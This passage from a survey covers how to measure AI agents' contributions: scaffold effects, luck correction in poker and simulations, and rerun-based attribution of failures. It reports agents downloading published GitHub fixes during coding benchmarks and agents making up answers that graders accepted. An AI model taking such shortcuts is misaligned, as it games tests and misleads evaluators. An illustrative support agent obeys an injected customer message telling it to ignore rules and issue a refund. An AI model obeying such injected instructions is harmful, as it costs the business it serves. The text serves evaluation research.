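Four of the six agents were only 6 to 9 points ahead of the plain search agent. The comparison is a little inexact because the search agent attempted 100 tasks with a slightly different mix of difficulty. Adjusted for the mix, its success rate is about 23%. The other agents also started on the right website and were told not to use Google. The search agent succeeded on nearly half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones, so the hard tasks are better evidence of navigation skill.

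Shortcuts explain only part of the drop from 90% to 61%. The new tasks were also harder, and WebVoyager's automatic grader had often accepted answers that agents made up.

### When the scaffold does the work

Comparing a model with a simple program can also show that the scaffold leaves the model little to do. On the published leaderboard of ComtradeBench, a benchmark on trade records, two leading models averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model averaged 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result.

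Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model do all of this work. Seven models each did the duplicate-removal task five times under both scaffolds. The original grader scored every episode, and a second score measured how closely the records matched the true ones, with 1 being a perfect match.

Under the original scaffold, all seven models submitted the same correct data, so each got 0.987 from the original grader and 1.000 for matching the true records. A better grader alone could not separate them, but their scores differed once they had to do the work themselves.

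| Model, doing all the work | Match with true records | Original grader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |

Removing the scaffold's help was not enough on its own either, because the original grader gave scores between 0.768 and 0.948 to models whose records were all correct. With the scaffold's help removed and the grader changed, average scores over five tasks ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama and a small Qwen model.

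Llama scored zero in the full version because it also had to write out every cleaned record, and it submitted an empty file. In an intermediate version, where it decided only whether to retry or skip a failed request, it collected about 83% of the records. Every model failed to write out the records in a larger task. The 750 records would have taken about 40,000 tokens (the word fragments that models write), but the limit was 6,000 or 12,000, so Zhang and colleagues left that task out.

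The intermediate version failed as a test for another reason. The only decision left to the models was whether to skip, and no model skipped in any of the 120 episodes, so there was no difference in their choices to compare.

### Swapping one finished scaffold for another

Removing a scaffold's help is a much bigger change than switching to a competing product. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared three scaffolds, or "harnesses", that programmers use: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. They had seven models use each one to fix faults in real software. They also reran models with nothing changed to see how much scores vary by chance.

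On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically changed the result on 13% of them, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was consistently best. On a larger set of tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

The scaffold did matter with some models. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it did not continue answers that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

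Liu and Han first had to cut off internet access, because in early runs 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the published fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs.

Other comparisons report larger effects. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, tried seven scaffolds with ten models on 274 office and software tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 for the tenth. They ran each combination once, so chance may explain part of the smaller gaps, but it could hardly explain the 39-point gap. *The Trinity* (2026) kept the model fixed while an automated process redesigned its scaffold, which raised average scores by 26 points on 18 benchmarks not used in the redesign.

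These results are compatible. Liu and Han's scaffolds were all finished products that left the main decisions to the model, so switching between them could change less. A scaffold that takes over decisions, or supplies help the model lacks, can change the score much more.

### Which system gets the credit

Before assigning credit, an evaluator has to say whether "the agent" means the model or the model with its scaffold. On ComtradeBench's leaderboard, the model and scaffold together scored 97.5 and deserve credit for a nearly perfect result. Measured against the script, the model contributed 0.7 points.

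Zhang and colleagues sensibly propose that a score supports a claim about the model only if the model made every decision the benchmark is supposed to test. If the scaffold made some of them, they say, the evaluator should either let the model make those decisions or attribute the score to the whole system.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that people use the same benchmark score to compare models, track progress in the field and choose a product. On one software benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. A company buying Claude Code with that model can use the second score, but someone comparing two models needs scores for both under the same scaffold, and preferably under several.

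*MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores into four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + variation between reruns

The interaction is what a particular pairing of model and scaffold adds or loses beyond their separate effects. In Liu and Han's results for the 45 hardest tasks, averaged over two runs each, OpenCode passed 6.5 more tasks than mini-SWE-agent when both used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but 3 fewer when both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so no single figure describes OpenCode's contribution with both models.

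### When removing a part misleads

Removing one part at a time also misleads an evaluator when the parts interact. In the duplicate-removal task, Claude Fable 5 got every record right with or without the original scaffold. On the leaderboard, replacing the model with a script lowered the score by less than a point. These results make neither the model nor the scaffold seem to matter much, even though at least one of them has to do the work. The same problem arose with the two support agents, since either could have closed the ticket alone.

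A weak part of an agent can also hide what a stronger part contributes. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), agents carry out experiments on a simulated laboratory bench. Three agents had success rates of 20%, 0% and 0% on five tasks. When software performed every physical operation for them, the rates rose to 90%, 80% and 70%. Removing the agents' scientific knowledge in the original test would have lowered their success rates little or not at all, because the agents failed before they could use it.

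The agent may also do badly just because its inputs have become strange. Fernandez and colleagues gave agents only the page's text, without screenshots, in four of their psychology experiments. Scores fell by 31% to 53%, even in the two experiments where the text contained everything the agent had to judge. The agents probably used the screenshots to find their way around the page, so the drop doesn't show that they looked at the pictures they were supposed to judge.

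Blanking an input therefore measures how much a trained planner relies on it, while training without the input measures how well a planner can do on the test without it. VAD's error with blank cameras was 0.46 metres, and the error of the blind planner, which was trained without cameras, was 0.35 metres.

A small average change can be misleading too. In *VibePrevisBench* (2026), where agents write code to build animated 3D scenes, replacing all images with a text placeholder lowered the average score on eight tasks by only 0.8 points. But individual scores moved by 5.5 points on average, some up and some down. With so few tasks, a real loss of several points could easily go unnoticed.

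Finally, a high blind score shows that a task is predictable, not that the full agent lacks the skill. Li and colleagues taught a simple camera planner to recognize the layout of the road. Its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, but on straight roads it rose from 0.40% to 0.91%. Turns made up only 13% of the test, so the overall rate rose despite the improvement in turns.

If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks with its observations and 50 without them, it may still have used them on all 60. The evaluator can learn more from the 50 tasks that the agent failed without observations, where guessing from habit was not enough.

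## Removing luck from an agent's score

An evaluator measures what an agent or one of its parts adds by subtracting one score from another, and both scores contain luck. In a dice game, for example, a good player can lose to a poor one because of the rolls. Luck averages out over enough episodes, but episodes cost money, so statisticians and game researchers have developed ways to remove some of the luck from each episode.

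### Starting value, choices and chance

The usual method relies on two quantities from reinforcement learning. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected outcome if a given policy plays on from that state. The value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the expected outcome if the agent takes action a now and the policy plays on afterwards. The difference between them is the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

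Take a dice game where a win scores 1 and a loss 0. The agent is in a position worth 0.5 and finds a move that raises its chance of winning to 0.7. Then the dice lose it the game. The move's advantage was 0.2, and the dice cost the agent 0.7:

0 = 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.7.

If the dice had been favorable, the sum would have been 1 = 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3. The move adds 0.2 either way. The dice add 0.3 in 70% of games and subtract 0.7 in the other 30%, so their average effect is zero.

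*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) shows that any episode can be split in this way. It treats chance as a second player, "nature", who moves after the agent. If the whole outcome G arrives at the end of the episode, the derivation takes three steps.

1. The agent's action moves the expected outcome from V(s) to Q(s, a). That change is the advantage.
2. Nature then picks the next state, s′, which moves the expected outcome from Q(s, a) to V(s′). That change is luck, B.
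3. Add up all the changes in the episode. Every value in between cancels, which leaves the final outcome minus the starting value.

So G = V(s₀) + (sum of the advantages) + (sum of the luck terms). Pan and Schölkopf call the advantages "skill". They also allow for rewards along the way and for later rewards that count for less, and the same cancellation still works.

### How an expert can show no skill

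That name can mislead, because V and Q depend on which policy chooses the remaining actions. If it is the agent's own policy, which is the obvious choice, V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the agent takes in that state, weighted by how often it takes them. The advantages are then deviations of Q from its own average, so they average zero for every agent, however good or bad.

Suppose the only other move in the dice game gives a 0.3 chance of winning. An agent that tosses a coin between the two moves has a starting value of 0.5, and its skill term is +0.2 in half its games and −0.2 in the other half. An agent that always finds the better move has a starting value of 0.7 and a skill term of zero in every game, because the starting value already includes all of its ability.

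The solution is to calculate V and Q for a reference policy, R, while the agent, with policy π, plays the games.

1. The split holds for any episode, whoever played it: G = V_R(s₀) + ΣA_R + ΣB_R.
2. Average both sides over the agent's episodes. The left side becomes V_π(s₀), the agent's expected outcome.
3. The luck terms average zero, because each is the gap between what nature did and the average of what nature could have done.
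4. What remains is V_π(s₀) − V_R(s₀) = E_π[ΣA_R].

The left side is the agent's contribution relative to R, so the advantages now add up to that contribution on average. This is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. With the coin-tosser as the reference, the expert earns 0.2 in every game, which matches 0.7 − 0.5.

The same arithmetic works for the support company. Its ordinary routine closes 96% of password resets, so each reset starts at 0.96. The agent gains 0.04 when it closes one and loses 0.96 when it doesn't. It closed 45 of 50, so its total is 45 × 0.04 − 5 × 0.96 = −3. Billing disputes start at 0.24, and the agent closed 30 of 50, so its total is 30 × 0.76 − 20 × 0.24 = +18. These totals match the contributions from the earlier comparison. The calculation would work even on the dispatcher's log, as long as the dispatcher sorted tickets only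 by kind.

Only the sum of the advantages has this meaning, and single terms can look absurd. On the winding road from the earlier example, where a driver who does nothing crashes, say that staying in the garage and arriving are both worth 0 and a crash is worth −100. With that idle driver as the reference, setting off has an advantage of −100 and steering round the last bend has an advantage of +100. The total is 0, which is right for a journey nobody needed. (Finding out which step of a language-model agent's episode mattered usually takes reruns.)

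### Correcting a poker hand

Luck makes skill particularly hard to measure in poker. In 2015 a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is a forced bet used as the unit for win rates. Professionals consider that margin huge, yet it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, introduced the correction that poker researchers now commonly use. It works as follows.

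1. Choose a value function, which is a rough estimate of what the player will win from each situation.
2. Go through the hand and stop wherever the probabilities of what came next are known. They always are for the cards. They are also known for the decisions of any player whose strategy the evaluator has, such as a program that can report its own probabilities.
3. At each of these points, add a correction: the average estimated value of everything that could have happened next, minus the estimated value of what did happen. A lucky card therefore produces a negative correction.
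4. Replace the actual winnings with an average over all the private cards the known player could have held, weighted by how likely that player was to have them and play the hand this way. The opponent could not see those cards and would have acted the same.
5. Add the corrections to that average.

An invented example shows steps 1 to 3 for the last card of a hand, where one card in four helps the player.

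| | Helpful card (1 in 4) | Other card (3 in 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual winnings | +24 | −8 | 0 |
| Estimated value after the card | +20 | −4 | +2 |
| Correction | −18 | +6 | 0 |
| Corrected winnings | +6 | −2 | 0 |

The average is still zero, but the gap between a lucky and an unlucky hand shrinks from 32 chips to 8. The average would be zero even if the estimates were wrong. For example, if the evaluator had swapped them by mistake, the corrected winnings would be +42 and −14, which are noisier than the uncorrected winnings but have the same average. The correction is the probability-weighted average of the estimates minus the estimate for the outcome that occurred. Its expected value is therefore zero whatever the estimates are, so the corrected score is unbiased. Burch and colleagues also point out that a player can't raise their expected score by adapting their play to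 the method.

Correcting a score for a player's own decisions preserves skill, because it removes only terms that average zero when we measure the player against its own policy. A good poker player has to bluff at random, and whether a particular bluff came up doesn't show how good the player is. The evaluator wants to keep the starting value, which is the player's expected winnings.

Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The standard deviation of a hand's result was 26.0 chips without correction, 21.3 when they corrected only for the cards and 8.1 with the full method. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the full method needs about a tenth as many hands as scoring without correction.

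Correcting for the cards alone helps little. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, analysed hands that people had played against another program, DeepStack. The cards alone typically explained between 0% and 2% of the variance in a hand's profit. The rest came from the players' varying choices and from how those choices combined with the cards, since an ace matters more when there is a lot of money in the pot. Cloud and Laber warn against reading their figure as the share of luck in poker. Luck can also come from players' choices, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the result is pure luck if both players choose at random.

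### Estimates fitted to the results

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes the value function does not depend on the hands being evaluated. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) shows how badly an evaluation can go wrong if the evaluator tunes the function on those same hands. The paper uses 10,000 published hands between human professionals and Pluribus, a six-player poker program.

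Kim and Sandholm first tuned the function to make the corrected results vary as little as possible. Even with this seemingly reasonable aim, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands. Poker players consider even 10 immense, and the players can't all have won, because they were playing for one another's chips. Kim and Sandholm then tuned the function to produce whatever result they wanted. Using the same hands, they could "prove" that any given player had won and also that the player had lost, each time with overwhelming statistical significance.

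They advise fixing the value function before seeing the data, and they know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule. The original evaluation of Pluribus shows what AIVAT can do. Pluribus lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands in actual chips, with a standard error of 8.8. After correction, it had won 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5.

Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands where the value function's estimates are less certain. This cut the number of hands needed by 43% compared with their unweighted estimator, though it can introduce some bias. The unweighted estimator was noisier than the uncorrected results, so the saving compared with those was smaller, about 27%.

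Luck can also affect a score through the decision about when to stop testing. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated a leaderboard with no real differences. An evaluator who kept checking an ordinary confidence interval and stopped at the first favourable result would have announced a false finding 61% of the time. Their method combines AIVAT with confidence intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator checks them. The value function can learn only from hands played before the one it is correcting.

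On 71,439 hands played by language-model agents, the correction cut the variance by a median factor of 54. With a confidence interval whose guarantee holds only approximately, estimating winnings to within one big blind per hand took a median of 74 times as many hands without the correction as with it. With an interval designed to give an exact guarantee, the ratio was 1.37, because that interval's width depended mostly on the largest possible payoff and hardly on the variance.

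### Language models at the poker table

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play 5,000 hands of poker each against GTO Wizard AI, a program stronger than any human. The evaluators knew the program's strategy, so they could correct for its random choices as well as for the cards. Results are in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Player | Actual chips | Corrected for luck |
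|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (extra high reasoning) | −26.3 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra high reasoning) | +29.1 | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 |
| Always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 |
| Acts at random | −301.7 | −284.9 |

Measured by chips alone, GPT-5.4 beat a superhuman opponent at nearly six times a strong professional's usual win rate. When the results were corrected for luck, it was clearly losing, and did slightly worse than GPT-5.3, which had lost heavily in chips. Finding this out by playing more hands would have been expensive. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915, so ten times as many would have cost about $19,000.

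With less noise, evaluators can also measure what a scaffold adds. In *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands to the same program. With a scaffold that picked out relevant advice from human experts for each decision, it lost 5.7. That improvement of 7.5 is far smaller than the 47 that luck had added to GPT-5.4's score.

### Giving both agents the same luck

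AIVAT needs known probabilities and a decent value function. A simpler correction needs only a simulator. Programs get their random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence every time. The evaluator runs the agent and the reference on the same seeds, then subtracts the results seed by seed. For outcomes X and Y,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

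When both policies run on the same seeds, an episode that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Their scores therefore have a positive covariance, instead of the zero covariance they would have with separate seeds, and part of the luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the two scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, sharing seeds makes the estimated difference as precise as ten times as many runs with separate seeds would.

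Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this on a simulated economy where a learning program sets taxes, with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered a standard index of wealth inequality by 0.039. With pairing, the 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027, which excludes zero. Treating the same runs as independent widened the interval to −0.097 to +0.018, which includes zero.

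Pairing doesn't help if the two agents' scores are uncorrelated, and it makes the estimate worse if they are negatively correlated. The agents can also stop facing the same events. For example, if a simulator draws a random number for every phone call, an extra call by one agent shifts all of its later draws.

Game Arena, a platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle where language models play one another, uses a version of this method. It can repeat a match under the same seed with the two models' positions swapped (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Schedule, Rank, Profile*). The swap also cancels the advantage of moving first, which in some games, such as Four in a Row, is enough to force a win.

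Outside a simulator, there is no random seed to reuse, so *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains a counterfactual world model instead. This model starts from what happened and predicts only what a different action would have changed, whereas an ordinary world model predicts what will happen after an action, including all the chance events. In a browser game where a dinosaur jumps over cacti, the counterfactual model takes a scene in which the dinosaur stood still and redraws it with the dinosaur jumping and the same cactus approaching.

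Kim and colleagues train agents using the imagined results as a baseline. These agents hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with an ordinary world model, although the second group's rate varied enormously between training runs. Kim and colleagues also prove that the method reduces variance when luck matters much more than the interaction between luck and actions.

An evaluator could use such a model to estimate contributions, but errors in the model, unlike errors in AIVAT's value function, would bias the estimate. Several accounts of the hidden luck can also fit the same observations. Kim and colleagues show that this doesn't bias the average used in training, but the accounts may differ on whether a particular game would have been won.

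### Identical agents, different scores

A coding agent's score varies by chance from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models, each with two scaffolds, on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults. Each combination of model and scaffold ran ten times at each of two settings of the model's randomness, making 60,000 attempts in total. Within each set of ten identical runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

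Even with the randomness turned down to zero, one Qwen model's score still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, because rounding and the way servers group requests can change which word comes next. Two runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

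Under Pan and Schölkopf's split, the better choice of words in the second run counts as skill because the agent made it. But that choice is also one of the terms that average zero when measured against the agent's own policy, so a developer who published only the better run would be reporting luck.

Few evaluators can say how likely a half-finished repair is to succeed, so the practical remedy is to repeat the runs. Bjarnason and colleagues observed a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36, assuming the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Using the same tasks for both agents removes differences in task difficulty, but not the chance variation within each agent's runs. Repeating the runs doesn't show how either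 agent would do on a different set of tasks.

### Precise, but compared with what?

Correcting for luck makes the estimate of a score or a difference more precise, but it doesn't determine which reference to compare the agent with. GPT-5.4's corrected poker result against GTO Wizard AI was −17.8 big blinds per 100 hands. GTO Wizard AI would break even on average against a copy of itself, so GPT-5.4's contribution relative to that program is also −17.8. Its contribution is +46.7 relative to always folding and +267 relative to acting at random. Slumbot, a former champion program, lost to GTO Wizard AI by 19.4 in 2022, which would put GPT-5.4 about level with it. Playing more hands would narrow the margin of error on all four comparisons, but a buyer or regulator would still have to decide which one matters.

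## Rerunning an episode to find which step or agent mattered

A developer can't tell which step to fix from a score for the whole agent, even a precise one. With a good recording of the episode, the developer can restart the agent from any recorded point, change something and see whether the outcome changes.

### Which step sent the refund?

*Causal Agent Replay*, a June 2026 paper that presents a method and open-source tool, opens with a customer-support agent that receives a customer message telling it to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out a decision made one step earlier, even though it looks like the cause of the failure.

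To test a step, the developer restores everything the agent had at that point: its instructions, its list of tools and the conversation so far. The agent then chooses again and continues to the end of the episode. Because the agent may choose differently each time, the developer repeats this many times and counts the wrong refunds. Here are invented results for 100 reruns from each point.

| Restart just before | Wrong refunds in 100 reruns |
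|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 40 |
| Deciding to refund | 40 |
| Issuing the refund | 100 |
| Writing the confirmation | 100 |

The recorded run issued a wrong refund, but 60 in 100 reruns that redraw the lookup do not. The lookup was harmless. These reruns avoid the refund because restarting at the lookup also makes the agent decide again. Redrawing any other step before the decision would appear to have the same effect.

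*Causal Agent Replay* therefore picks the last step at which redeciding still changes the outcome, meaning the last step whose estimated effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that step is the decision. The rule needs many reruns, because with too few, the interval for a late step with a small effect will include zero, and the rule will pick an earlier step.

Subtracting neighbouring rows of the table avoids the problem in another way. The lookup left the risk of a wrong refund at 40%, and the decision raised it to 100%. Each change is the advantage of that action, measured against the agent's own policy.

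### Redraw, replace or remove

The tool can make five kinds of change at a step:

1. Redraw the action from the same policy.
2. Force a particular action.
3. Replace the result that a tool returned.
4. Edit the conversation history.
5. Switch to a different model from that step on.

Other researchers remove an agent. Redrawing an action, replacing it with a default and removing the agent each measure something different, as another invented table shows.

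| Change at the decision step | Wrong refunds in 100 reruns | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw from the same policy | 40 | Was this decision typical of the agent? |
| Replace with a refusal | 5 | Would refusing have prevented the refund? |
| Remove the agent and leave the ticket to staff | 2 | Would the refund have gone out without the agent? |

(A forced refusal doesn't prevent every refund, because the agent may read the message again and change its mind.)

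Redrawing finds unlucky choices but misses faults the agent repeats every time, which are usually the ones most worth fixing. If the agent always fell for the trick, all 100 redrawn decisions would lead to a refund, as the recorded one did, and no step would seem to matter. Forcing a refusal would still reveal the fault.

### Two steps that fail together

*Causal Agent Replay* also estimates Shapley values for steps. It keeps some steps as they were, redraws the others and measures how often the run fails. It tests this on a simulated three-step episode that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The true Shapley values add up to 0.91, which is the recorded failure, counted as 1, minus the 0.09 probability that a fresh run fails. This implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

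| Method | First step | Second step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw from the step onwards and compare with the recorded run | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| Advantage | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Shapley value, exact | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |
| Shapley value, estimated from reruns | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The estimated total was 0.909, including a value near zero for the third step, so the estimator works well in this case. The simple redraw counts much of the effect twice. The advantages add up correctly but are larger for the second step, because the first error raises the risk of failure only from 9% to 30%, while the second makes failure certain. The last-step rule would select only the second step, although getting either the first or the second step right would have prevented the failure.

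### Asking a model to read the transcript

Reruns cost money, so many developers would rather have a language model read the transcript and identify the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test of this, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the responsible agent and step in each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

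GPT-4o read the transcripts in three ways: all at once, step by step, and by repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the error. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right 14.2%. Random guessing, averaged over the same conditions, would have found the step 11.6% of the time. On the automatically built teams, reading the whole transcript at once found the step less often than guessing would have (about 13% against 19%).

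Newer models and methods do better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the three ways of reading with three recent models, which found between 14.7% and 37.5% of the steps. Its own method, which first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, found 52.7%. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each step from a language model's internal activations as the model reads the transcript. It beat the strongest method it was compared with by 5.65 points on the automatically built teams and 9.19 on the hand-built one.

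These scores measure agreement with the experts. Who&When defines the step at fault as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success, but the experts judged this from the logs and did not rerun the episodes. If the support agent should have noticed the trick during the lookup, this definition would select the lookup, while the last-step rule in *Causal Agent Replay* would select the decision.

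Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, reran failed episodes. A language model that was given the right answer proposed a small correction to each step in turn, and the agents finished the task from there. The earliest step whose correction led to success was labelled as the cause of the failure. They also introduced errors into single steps of successful episodes and kept the episodes that then failed. The two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which they used to train a small model. When neither model was given the right answer, the small model did about as well as the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 at finding the step responsible for each failure in Who&When. It found the step in 20.7% of the hand-built team's episodes, against 19.0% for Claude, and in 37.3% of the other episodes, against 38.8%.

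The algorithm as published tries each correction only once, so a correction can appear to work by chance. If an episode would succeed on 30% of reruns with or without a correction, there is a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) that at least one of the first three corrections will appear to work.

### Rerunning the original action too

The remedy is to rerun the original action too, as a control, instead of assuming that it would fail again. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, did this in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. At each of 172 steps, Zhang reran the original action and four alternatives 16 times each, then repeated this with fresh randomness, for a total of 27,520 reruns.

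The two sets of estimated effects had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the correlation between their rankings of the steps was only 0.33. A few large effects can produce a high correlation between the estimates even when many small effects change order. In the second set, only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero. Someone who used 16 reruns per action to list the most important steps could easily get a different list the next time. Rankings within a single episode were more stable, though they often contained ties.

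Zhang also tried to rescue 30 failed episodes, using a score to choose which step to change and the first set of reruns to choose the new action. With two of the three scores tested, success was 8.5 points higher than when the original action was rerun at the same step. Compared with changing a randomly chosen step in the same way, the advantage was only 3.3 points, and its confidence interval included zero. The new actions were therefore better than the originals, but using the scores to choose the step may have been no better than choosing at random.

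A rerun can diverge from the original even when nothing is changed. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) found that coding agents' software environments could be restored exactly from the recorded commands in 707 of 708 cases, but that the models were much harder to repeat. Even with randomness set to zero, one model departed from its original actions in 90% to 96% of restarts, and another did so in about half. Switching to a different model changed the very next action in about three quarters of early restarts, compared with 6% to 35% when the model stayed the same. Some of the apparent effect of a change is therefore ordinary variation, and only the control runs show how much.

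Even restoring the same text may not restore the same state, because feeding the transcript back in recomputes the intermediate calculations the model stored while writing, with slightly different results. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested this effect on single tokens where the model had been nearly undecided. Two reruns from the stored calculations disagreed about a token's credit in 9% to 23% of cases. Feeding the text back in changed the credit 14 to 28 percentage points more often.

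### What was one agent's message worth?

Researchers who trained teams of agents faced the same question before language models. In 2018 Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues introduced COMA, short for "counterfactual multi-agent", which compares an agent's action with what that agent would usually have done while everyone else's actions stay fixed. Agent i's credit is

Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, a with agent i's action changed to a′),

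where a is the whole team's combined action, πᵢ(a′) is the probability that agent i would choose a′, and the sum runs over all its available actions. Suppose its three options would succeed 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, and it picks them with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The average is 60%, so the best option earns a credit of 0.3. An older method, difference rewards, uses a fixed default action in place of this average.

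COMA estimates Q with a trained network called a critic, because a team of robots can't easily go back and try another move. COMA also needs a list of possible actions, which agents that write messages don't have.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that when a team of agents communicates only through recorded text, an episode can be rerun from an earlier point. They restore the record up to one message and sample several alternatives to that message from the same agent. The rest of the team then finishes the task several times from each alternative, which is credited with how much better it did than the others.

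This method was tested on two agents solving mathematics problems, one writing a plan and the other the solution. Rankings based on four runs of each alternative plan had a correlation of 0.69 with reference rankings based on 16 fresh runs each. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room to do better. Rankings from a critic trained on runs of the same team had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference. Teams trained with credit from reruns solved 82.8% of one set of problems, compared with 74.5% when every message got the same team score and 69.3% with a critic.

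In longer chains, it is much harder to measure how much the first message contributed. When the reruns were split in half, the two halves' rankings of the first agent's alternative messages had a correlation of 0.64 in the team of two, 0.15 in a team of five and 0.01 in a team of ten. The correlation fell mainly because the real differences in value between the alternatives shrank by a factor of about 25 between two agents and ten. The noise also roughly doubled. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, so its choice of message hardly affected the result. By the paper's formula, each half would need about 65 runs of every alternative for the correlation to reach 0.5.

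Chen and colleagues also removed an agent's input, by blanking the first message in a three-agent team on 150 problems. On the 52 problems where the choice of message clearly mattered, blanking it moved the success rate up or down by an average of 20 points. These changes nearly cancelled out, so having the agent added only about 2 points overall. Someone deciding whether to keep the agent needs that overall figure. A developer trying to improve the agent's messages needs to compare them with one another, because blanking a message shows only whether having one helped.

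### Changes that would have happened anyway

An agent's surroundings also change for reasons unrelated to its actions. In *Did I Do That?*, Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021) built the Controlled Effect Network to separate the changes an agent causes from those that normally happen. They compare the change after an action with the average change over all the actions the agent could have taken. They rejected inaction as the baseline because it would hide the effects of doing nothing. For example, an agent that stays next to a bomb loses health, but comparing its inaction with inaction would show no effect.

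The network predicts the next change on the screen using two branches, only one of which receives the agent's action as input. Training pushes the branch without the action to predict as much as it can, which leaves the other with only what depends on the action. In simple games, the network distinguished the agent's own movement from that of a randomly moving spider, and it identified boxes the agent had pushed and distant lights it had switched on with a button. It was less accurate in the more complex Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where most of the pixels it got wrong were close to the right object.

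Averaging over actions makes an agent's blame depend on how many moves would have saved it, even though one is enough. If three of four possible moves would escape the bomb, the normal loss is a quarter of the damage, and an agent that stays is blamed for the other three quarters. If only one move would escape, the agent is blamed for just a quarter. The network also compares only consecutive moments, so it can detect that the agent pressed a button but not that pressing it won the game.

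*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) deals with delayed effects by dividing the final outcome among all of one agent's steps. Its imagined reruns keep the recorded chance events as long as the situation and action match the record, and draw new ones when either differs. This removes some of the luck from the comparison.

In one test, the first of about 100 actions leads to one of two branches. The last action decides the reward on one branch, and a coin toss decides it on the other. Of the methods they compared, only theirs both gave the last action no credit on the coin-toss branch and gave the first action more credit for leading to the other branch. When they added noise to the rewards, agents trained with their method learned to choose that other branch more reliably than agents trained with any of the others. Without the noise, several other methods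 did as well or better.

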